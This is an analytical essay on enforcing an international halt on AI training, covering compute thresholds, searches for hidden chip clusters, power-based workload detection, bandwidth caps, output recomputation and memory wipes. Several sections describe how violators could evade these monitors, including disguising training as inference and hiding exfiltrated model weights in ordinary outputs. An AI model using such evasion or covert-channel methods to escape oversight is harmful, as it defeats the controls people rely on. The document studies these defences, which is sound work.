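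One test for inference would be to give a strong open-weight model 16 H100s for six months, with no human help, and measure how much it reduces the computing needed to reach a fixed score. Evaluators would then have to try its methods on a larger run, since many that work on small models fail on big ones. A reduction of a few per cent would support the exemption for unmonitored clusters, but a tenfold reduction would mean that the MIRI draft allows anyone with half a million dollars to undermine it.

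Better evidence about the leading companies exists but isn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Even people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Anthropic plans to bring in more outside evaluators with access like its own risk assessors have. Governments negotiating a halt would need at least that much access to every leading company in the United States and China.

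## Can clusters just above the limit be found?

Inspectors could have full access to every leading AI company and still miss an undeclared cluster. How much that matters depends on how small a cluster can be and still break the limit.

At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²² operations in a year. Dividing a training limit by this number gives the smallest cluster that can break the limit within a year:

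| Limit on training | Smallest cluster that breaks it in a year | Power it draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI draft) | 32 H100s | about 32 kilowatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (Pause Button paper) | 320 H100s | about 320 kilowatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (*A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human*) | 32,000 H100s | about 32 megawatts |

Thirty-two H100s fill four servers and cost about a million dollars. Finding every illegal cluster still wouldn't enforce the lower limit that the MIRI draft sets on post-training, because a legal cluster can exceed it.

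### Why the search fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any chips able to break an agreement must be under some form of control. For each of three tasks (watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones), they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the size below which a policy stops working. Only the search for hidden chips has a breaking point that a falling limit would soon reach.

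Keeping monitored chips compliant costs more under a low limit, because more owners are able to break the limit, but it isn't much harder. Inspectors watch each chip, so it matters little whether a violation would take 100,000 chips or 100. If the monitoring leaves doubts, the operator can cut the power to the whole building from a single point. This applies only to specialised AI chips, because older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether measurements from outside the chip could always make up for that.

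Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC has no rival of similar scale in the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they use. Under the MIRI draft, countries would announce chip transfers 14 days ahead and update their registers of clusters every 90 days. If the limit were very low, simpler chips from a small secret factory might be enough to break it, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

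If tracking works, governments have to search only once, when the agreement starts, because no new chips can reach hidden sites afterwards. But that search gets harder as the limit is lowered, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more ordinary buildings to check.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so cooling equipment best distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this equipment becomes less distinctive at smaller sites. The last column of the table below shows how quickly a site of each size could break MIRI's limit.

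| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Sites with similar equipment or power use | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Aluminium smelters, desalination plants | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chemical plants | 28 hours |
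| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses | 117 days |

The largest sites also need transmission lines that show up even on public satellite images. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has secretly converted it.

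The chips in a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres, but their cooling equipment is out of proportion to a building that size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A cluster of 1,000 has no towers, because they are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The whole facility for a cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units are of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

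A test of Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which tries to recognise data centres, fits this pattern. The classifier identified every site above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single open study. The study shows that detection is possible at that size, but it doesn't show that smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Four misses are also weak evidence, because a classifier that finds a third of small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in five. The perfect score on large sites also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the classifier would wrongly flag, which matters to inspectors who have to visit them.

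Electricity records provide a separate clue, because a data centre draws almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. However, smelters, large hospitals and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified also draw steady power. Electricity records are therefore most useful in combination with images, since a site that looks ordinary may still have an unusual electricity bill. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over the country and can also photograph only the outside. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors could help to confirm a suspected underground site, but inspectors would already have to be close to it.

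All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a cluster. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be hard to hide. They say they haven't investigated concealment enough and that the uncertainty is large.

Even researchers looking for data centres that aren't hidden have had mixed results. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI expects some sites to be so obscure that no news report or database mentions them, and says that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. A 100-megawatt site is ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to fail, though Epoch AI has none of a government's powers to demand information.

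### Chips without a named owner

Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Most of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many more of them, leaving about a million untraced. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since a cluster can't contain more chips than remain untraced. The bound is too high to be reassuring, because a million chips, each running at half an H100's 8-bit speed, could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days.

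Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers sites that hold only 15% of the chips. Epoch AI chose to focus on large sites, so a fuller search would find more.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about what governments could find. Its *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in giant data centres and customer records lead to the rest. Of 20.2 million chips, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000. *Introducing Plan A* says a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion, but warns that a deal between distrustful countries becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university's hardware.

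The group gives an 80% chance that a Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without leaving unambiguous evidence for the United States. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group calls its analysis of covert projects a best guess on which team members had different intuitions. Today, 0.1% would be about 20,000 chips, which is more than 600 times the number needed to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a year but too few to pass 10²⁷. At 1.4%, a violator could pass both limits with the hidden chips.

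### Which limit a search can support

An undetected cluster of just under 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours and 10²⁵ in 12 days, but would need more than three years to pass 10²⁷. The smallest cluster that can break MIRI's 10²⁴ limit within a year is therefore about 1/300 the size of the smallest site that satellites reliably detect, while the smallest that can break a 10²⁷ limit is about three times the size of that site. If nobody is concealing anything, a satellite search could support the highest proposed limits, but not one as low as MIRI's.

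A higher limit is easier to enforce because it permits most of what inspectors can't find, so ease of enforcement is a weaker argument for a high ceiling than it looks. In one year, the same hidden cluster could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The MIRI draft forbids that run but might fail to catch it, while a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP allows it, in some plans with a licence. Raising the limit does nothing for someone who thinks a run of that size could be catastrophic.

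The advantage may also be brief. If methods improved threefold a year and governments lowered the limit to match, the smallest violating cluster would shrink from 32,000 H100s to 10,000 in about a year. Newer chips would shorten that time further, because they provide the same computing speed in a smaller building.

A low cluster limit also helps when inspectors find something by accident. An undeclared room with 500 H100s is itself a violation under the MIRI draft. If the rule limited only the size of training runs, inspectors would have to prove what those chips had been used for.

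The low limit does require much more precise tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten say that tracking new chips works in principle at any limit, but they accept that smaller quantities are easier to divert. If diverting 32 chips is enough for a violation, a register of 20.2 million chips can't miss even two in every million. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, it could miss about 1,600 per million. No inventory of a mass-produced good is likely to meet the stricter standard, so the low limit makes chips harder to track as well as harder to search for.

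Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, Aguirre's plan and the Pause Button paper, include neither surveillance nor human sources for finding hidden chips. This omission matters less for Aguirre's plan than it would for a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, because breaking Aguirre's ceiling takes tens of thousands of chips.

### Searching with a government's powers

Governments could search for these clusters without relying on satellites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend concentrating on chips rather than buildings, because the chip supply chain involves few companies and secret data centres may be hard to detect. Governments could require every owner of a covered cluster to report it, then check the reports against several years of sales records from chipmakers and server manufacturers.

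*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so documents from the suppliers of those components could also reveal hidden sites. It also suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities. Similar checks could show whether a declared data centre had a hidden room.

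Scher and colleagues rate each method by the size of cluster it can help find, and they largely agree with Koopmanschap and Barten about physical detection. They give satellites and power monitoring no role at 100 H100-equivalents or below. For a government searching its own territory, they consider sales records only somewhat useful at those sizes. For clusters of 16, they rate four methods as very useful: compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips, black-market monitoring, and sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers.

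Reporting and payments mostly reach owners willing to cooperate. Stings and market monitoring can catch people who are still buying, but they are less likely to expose someone who bought 32 chips before the treaty and has stopped trading.

Smuggling tests how well governments track chips after a sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000, less than half that median.

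A treaty might do better, since Chinese police would help find smuggled chips instead of leaving the job to American investigators. But they would have no reason to help if their own government were hiding the chips. Most domestic methods likewise work against private owners only if the state wants to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's searches, the legal obstacles, or what governments would do after detecting a violation.

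Whistleblowers and challenge inspections are two ways to detect secret state projects. The MIRI draft would cancel any contract that forbids staff to report violations, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large project than a small one, because a large data centre needs builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might talk. Four servers in an existing building might need only one or two people. But a state that wanted an advantage over its rival would be unlikely to stop at four servers, and a secret site with thousands of chips would involve many more people.

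In a challenge inspection, foreign inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The MIRI draft requires the host country to admit them within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision and lets officials search vehicles leaving in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If one hidden cluster were among 1,000 equally suspicious buildings, 20 visits would have a 2% chance of finding it. The chance would reach 50% if other evidence narrowed the list to 40 buildings.

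The inspections also need the Council's unanimous approval, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own soil. A refusal would alarm the other side, which still wouldn't know what was in the building. American agencies might therefore want methods that don't depend on Chinese consent. IFP, a US policy institute, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally.

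Test-ban negotiators faced the same difficulty in the early 1960s. According to War on the Rocks, the two sides based their proposed numbers of inspections on political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither number came from a technical expert. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections. Governments negotiating a halt could likewise exempt clusters too small to find, but this would permit runs far above 10²⁴ FLOP.

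### How fast the search must go

Article V of the MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. An appendix describes a slower schedule, in which authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Since most chips are in a few large facilities, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring most chips long before they have found most clusters.

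Each deadline is close to the time that the smallest cluster in its group would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but the larger clusters in each group are much faster. A cluster of 99 H100s could complete six forbidden runs before its deadline at the end of the second year. Even the 120-day deadline in Article V would leave it just enough time for one.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged search gives states more opportunities to hide chips. To reduce this risk, they want governments to begin monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect, and to send officials to the major data centres on the first day so that no chips leave. These precautions would make it harder to remove chips from large sites, which are also the easiest to find, but would do little to help find a cluster of 99 H100-equivalents.

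### Training spread over small sites

A violator might also spread one training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. The MIRI draft forbids such a network, but each site could look legal when inspectors found it.

The draft's memory limit is meant to counter this, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes the simulations behind it. MIRI estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model as large as the leading ones and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret.

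The estimate is for very large models, and it extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. A run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would need far fewer sites, so fewer people would know about it and inspectors would have fewer chances to find a site. The memory limit is therefore a better defence against a secret rival to the leading companies than against small violations of MIRI's threshold.

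### A trial search

Governments could measure how well such searches work before they sign a treaty. An independent referee would place working clusters of 32, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents among the ordinary buildings of a region, using existing clusters where possible. A search team that didn't know the locations would get the sales records, electricity data, satellite images, interviews and fixed number of inspections that the treaty would allow. The referee would record which clusters the team found, how long it took and how many other buildings it searched.

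The trial would need a reasonable number of clusters of each size. If the team found 29 out of 29 clusters of one size, for example, the referee could say with about 95% confidence that the team would find at least nine in ten of that size. Some of the clusters should belong to people whose job is to conceal them, since otherwise the trial would measure only how well the team finds clusters that nobody is hiding. American and Chinese teams could then search each other's territory to see how much they would miss without the host government's help.

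How quickly the team found clusters would matter as much as how many it found. To prevent a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to find a cluster of 32 chips within a year, one of 100 within 117 days and one of 1,000 within 12 days. If it could do this even for concealed clusters, the main practical objection to MIRI's floor would be much weaker. If it found the 10,000-chip clusters but few of the smaller ones, the lowest limit it could enforce against a year-long run would be about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

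## Can inspectors tell inference from training?

Even a perfect search would only locate the chips. A halt that allows inference leaves those chips running, so inspectors also have to check what each declared data centre is doing. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days with 1% of its chips while the other 99% served customers.

Checking that chips are off is much easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest disconnecting the data centre from its main and backup power supplies. Inspectors could confirm this by measuring the electricity entering the site, checking for generators and perhaps using thermal cameras. Governments could be ready to do this in less than a year. The check works best if the whole building has no power, because the few dozen chips that could break the limit in a year draw so little electricity that lights, pumps and other computers could mask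 them. This would also cut power to any other important computers in the building, so Scher and Thiergart want operators to keep those away from AI chips.

Inspectors could read the code on every machine in a running data centre. This would need little new technology, but it would expose models and methods that a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Most research is therefore on ways to check what the machines are doing without exposing them.

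*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sorts the options into six layers. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The other three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The report focuses on projects that use thousands of chips for months, far more than it takes to break MIRI's limit.

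### Measuring power

A chip's power draw changes with the kind of work it does. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces of the current flowing into one NVIDIA H200. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't encountered. Training was especially recognisable when the chip updated the model's weights. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of these, a detector that had learned only from the other disguises still caught at least 99% of the training.

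Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from chips' own sensors to detect training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. An operator could also falsify the sensor readings, so external sensors are more suitable for a treaty between rivals.

Both detectors learn from examples of forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart proposed that inspectors instead record the power pattern of approved work while they have temporary access to the code, and later look for anything that differs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 running a small language model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary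 inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

If 100,000 chips each had such a monitor, that rate would mean about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though it is based on a single alarm, which is too little evidence for a reliable estimate. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a weather simulation rather than training. The method depends heavily on good recordings. In one check, a monitor using a reference from about four minutes of inference wrongly flagged 29% of the inference on other days. A faulty recording can also make the monitor miss training, so Kimpson wants inspectors to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with work they know to be training.

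A single power meter for the whole building would be easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a detector that looks for this rhythm in five-minute recordings. The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of the recordings, but a full day of evidence still exposed 87% of the runs. In a small experiment, the same disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to a given standard.

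Nobody has yet tested this detector on a real data centre. Permitted work with a similar rhythm, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, could set it off. The simulation gave the forbidden run 90% of the site's AI power and treated smaller training runs as harmless background. It is therefore little evidence that the detector would catch a forbidden run on 1% of the chips, which would be enough to violate MIRI's limit.

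### Limiting communication

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange adjustments to its weights, while chips that serve customers mostly exchange text. Governments could therefore limit training by removing the fast cables between groups of chips. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026), Joshua Clymer estimates that these cables carry about 400 gigabytes a second. He estimates that inference needs only about 20 kilobytes a second for a rack of 100 chips, based on dividing Google's monthly traffic of 480 trillion tokens (pieces of text) among the equivalent of 3 million H100s.

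A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would still allow text inference. At that rate, sending a 10-gigabyte set of training adjustments would take 28 hours, compared with a fortieth of a second over the fast cables, and ordinary training needs thousands of such exchanges.

Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits one of the most promising methods for early use. Inspectors would need modified network equipment, cameras and access to the building, but not to the code. But strict limits might allow text and not images or video. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored attempts at tasks, needs little communication, so bandwidth limits alone may not be enough.

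The limits also don't restrict what happens inside each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give 128 chips as an example of a group, which suits their aim of preventing very large training runs. But a group of 128 H100s could break MIRI's limit on its own in three months. Groups of 16 would be much slower, but they would barely have enough memory to run the largest open models.

### Rerunning a sample of the output

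Output recomputation checks whether the declared model produced the text that leaves the servers. The company declares its model, and taps on the cables then record everything that goes in and out. Inspectors choose random samples from the recording, run the declared model on the same inputs and compare its outputs with the recorded ones.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its operator is honest. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the model's scores for possible next tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, although the software always picked the highest-scoring token. Commercial systems usually also add randomness on purpose.

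Karvonen and colleagues remove most of this variation by giving the company and the inspectors the same seed, the starting value from which software generates its random numbers. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, and where they differ there are usually only two or three alternatives. The company does no extra work. Inspectors can process a whole answer at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it. With 300 tokens, the method could reliably detect that a provider was running a compressed version of the declared model.

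The remaining mismatches leave room to hide data in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this as a way to steal a model. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the paper's checks reduced the hidden information to less than 0.5% of the output. In the paper's example, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

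An inspector can't raise an alarm at every mismatch. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that honest servers mismatched on 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, depending on the model, and that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch. The paper's method looks for mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain and adds up the evidence over many answers. It keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the model, the software and the mix of questions don't change.

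In their simulations, the method caught every leak by an attacker who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers. It missed some slower leaks by attackers who knew the seed. For one model, 250 answers weren't enough to detect any of the leaks of about 0.03 bits per token. If a token takes 17 bits to store, that rate is about 0.2% of the output. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking can reduce the capacity of the hidden channel but can't eliminate it, because a server has to send out answers.

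Recomputation also requires the model's weights, which neither the United States nor China would want to hand over. Scher and Thiergart would rerun the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but governments would have to build one first. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which MIRI hosts, proposes recording the traffic and then rerunning random samples in rooms with no outside connection, so that the two sides don't have to trust the same chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for the recording step. It would have to handle millions of data packets a second without giving inspectors the company's secrets.

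Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm the result without revealing the weights, but they are still very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Wiping memory

Anyone secretly training a model has to store it between steps. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring operators to erase their servers regularly and reload only approved models. The difficulty is proving that the memory is empty.

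Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a prototype in which a server fills its memory with numbers that take a long time to calculate. The inspector then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. That is too little time to recalculate a number, so a server that answers correctly must have stored them all, which leaves no space for anything else.

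Based on tests with H200s, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of chips in NVIDIA's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting the disks. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. The firm wants a wipe to take minutes, and the disks are the main obstacle. One disk that the manufacturer rated at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 170 when the firm filled it completely.

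The wipe must cover all the memory at once, or data could move from one part to another. It must also be nearly complete, because a small model can fit in one gigabyte, which Clymer calculates is only 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 recent chips. Amodo Design thinks it can keep the unwiped part below about a gigabyte, which would be nearly enough. Frequent wipes would also interrupt service, and a data centre that stopped for one minute in every ten would lose a tenth of its work.

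### Accounting for all the work

Inspectors could also check whether the declared inference accounts for all the chips' work. They would rerun a sample of requests, use it to estimate how much computing or memory all the requests needed, and compare this with the site's capacity. If the two nearly match, little capacity was left for training. But the estimate can't be exact. Scher and Thiergart note that chips sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, so a job declared as 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵.

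A power meter can help inspectors because every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how much it helps. On the NVIDIA A100 chips they tested, the energy used per operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending mainly on the number format. Even when inspectors knew the format of the declared work, power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because it measures capacity in the declared format, and the chip works faster in simpler formats.

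That bound is a worst case in which every uncertainty favours the cheater, but a schedule the researchers constructed could still hide at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose further restrictions. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran, which inspectors would have to confirm by recomputation.

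### Checks built into the chips

Some AI chips can already confirm which code is running in a sealed part of the chip, a feature called confidential computing. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, proposes extending such features, which are now piecemeal, to cover a whole data centre and adding security cameras that outsiders could access. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state.

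A design called FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee") would put a second processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The second processor could count the AI chip's operations, compare its memory with the declared work, or restrict which other chips it communicates with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes systems in which a training run can start only after every party has signed it cryptographically.

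These checks would show inspectors the most about what a chip is doing, but they are also the furthest from being ready to use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists obstacles including unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side might not trust, and warns that governments might have to replace insecure chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a FlexHEG for existing chips in less than two years, not counting mass production.

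### How accurate the checks have to be

Clymer asked how good these checks must be to slow AI training substantially, assuming that a developer might also have about 5% of its computing in secret data centres. He concluded that any one of three levels would probably be enough against the training methods of the time:

| Check | Level Clymer considers sufficient | Prototype or estimate |
|---|---|---|
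| Computation accounted for | Over 95% | All but 5.9%, on A100s with a perfect meter (Kimpson and colleagues) |
| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | 43 minutes per wipe without disks, about 24 hours with them (Amodo Design) |
| Output that recomputation can't explain | Below 0.01% | Below 0.5%, for one model (Rinberg and colleagues) |

When Clymer wrote, he knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels. He put the unexplained output of existing prototypes at about 1%, a hundred times too much, and called it an open question whether governments could get such checks working quickly. But in a later note, he thought developers could build the checks at short notice and would probably have prototypes of some within a few months. He considered memory accounting and output recomputation the most workable.

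None of the results in the table meets Clymer's standard. The accounting result comes close, but unexplained output would have to fall another fiftyfold. Clymer expected his levels to delay training by at least a year while developers looked for new methods, but he made no such prediction for a period when AI was rapidly speeding up research.

His levels are meant to slow the largest training runs, so they are far too loose for MIRI's limit. If inspectors accounted for 95% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5% would equal the work of 5,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two days. To rule out such a run over a year, inspectors would have to account for 99.97% of the work. For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, 68% would be enough. A lower limit on training therefore makes it much harder to leave large data centres running, even if they are meant only for inference.

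Combining the checks would help. Unexplained computing might be scattered over thousands of chips, and bandwidth limits and wipes would make it harder to combine into a single training run. If two checks each missed one violation in ten and their failures were unrelated, together they would miss one in a hundred. But accounting by power depends on recomputation to confirm the declared work, so an error in one could undermine the other.

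### A test at a working data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for pilot projects and red teams, groups that try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. The most useful pilot would take place at a data centre with at least 1,000 H100s and real customers. For several months, a referee would secretly decide when the operator trained models and on how many chips, from 16 up to the whole site. The operator's team would know how every check worked and try to hide the training. Inspectors would have to find it without seeing the code or weights.

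The referee would record how much training went undetected, how often inspectors raised false alarms and how much the checks slowed the service. Another team would try to extract the operator's secrets through the inspection equipment, because a government that expected its models to be stolen would refuse the checks however accurate they were.

The results would need scaling up for larger sites. At a site with 1,000 chips, 1% of the computing is ten chips, which would take about three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same share would take 12 days. If the undetected share stayed below 0.03% despite serious attempts at concealment, Krueger's objection that these controls are immature would be much weaker. If it was several per cent, inspectors could still enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP at a 100,000-chip site, but governments that wanted MIRI's limit would have to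 switch off most large data centres until the checks improved.

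## Can inspectors tell permitted training from forbidden training?

Some training stays legal under a halt, so an inspector who has established that a data centre is training a model still has to decide whether that training is permitted. Under the MIRI draft, this means checking the methods of medium-sized runs and judging which larger runs deserve an exemption. The job is easier than policing inference in one respect, because the developer has declared the run and has to show inspectors the code. Nobody has to search for the chips or infer their use from a power meter.

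### The approval procedure

Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer has to show the treaty's technical authority the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector must both confirm that the code uses only approved methods and agree to the run. Inspectors can read the material at the site or through a secure connection, but they can't take data or storage devices away. If the developer withholds data, the authority can refuse the run for that reason alone.

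A developer may need to adjust a training run partway through, so the authority approves a set of small changes in advance and the developer reports each one it makes. If one partly trained model shows worrying abilities, the authority can pause all runs of the same kind.

The list of approved methods, which Scher and colleagues call the AI Technique Whitelist, can cover almost every choice a developer makes. These choices include the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), the training algorithm, how data is selected and generated, and how the work is divided among chips. Above 10²² FLOP, a method that isn't on the list is forbidden even if nobody thinks it is dangerous. The authority can add methods, but the United States and China can each veto an addition.

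The authority can exempt driving, medical and safety-testing projects, and any others its director considers safe, from the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP. For these kinds of projects between the two thresholds, it can grant a presumption of approval, meaning it approves them unless there is a reason to refuse. Either country can veto an exemption. The draft sets no maximum size for an exempted run, so a mistaken exemption could allow a model far larger than the general rule permits.

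### Where real models fall

Most developers don't publish how much computing they used, but outsiders can often estimate it. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the standard approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula can be applied to Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a version with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each token being one letter of DNA. Training it took an estimated 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, took about 10²³. These figures are rough because the formula was designed for transformers, the architecture behind most chatbots, and Evo 2 uses a different one.

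The protein model ESM3 is even closer to the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* reports training compute of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the precise figure is 1.07 × 10²⁴. Stopping the run about 6.5% early would have kept it under the limit.

The table shows how the draft would treat a new training run of the same size as each of these models:

| Model | Trained on | FLOP | Treatment of a new run |
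|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, 111 million parameters | Brain scans | 2 × 10²⁰ | No permission needed |
| ESM2, 150 million parameters | Proteins | About 10²¹ | No permission needed |
| ProtBERT | Proteins | 6 × 10²¹ | No permission needed |
| Evo 2, smaller version | DNA | About 10²³ | Approval needed |
| GPT-3 | General text | 3.1 × 10²³ | Approval needed |
| Qwen3-4B | General text | 8.6 × 10²³ | Approval needed |
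| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |
| Qwen3-8B | General text | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Evo 2, larger version | DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |

Inspectors would never review many useful systems, because training them takes less compute than the approval threshold. The BrainLM figure comes from *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), and a run of that size would take 16 H100s less than four hours. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) puts several smaller protein models at between 10²¹ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is also below the threshold.

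Size alone is a poor guide to which models are general. Without exemptions, the draft would ban ESM3, which handles only proteins, but would only require approval for GPT-3, which could write essays and answer questions on almost any subject.

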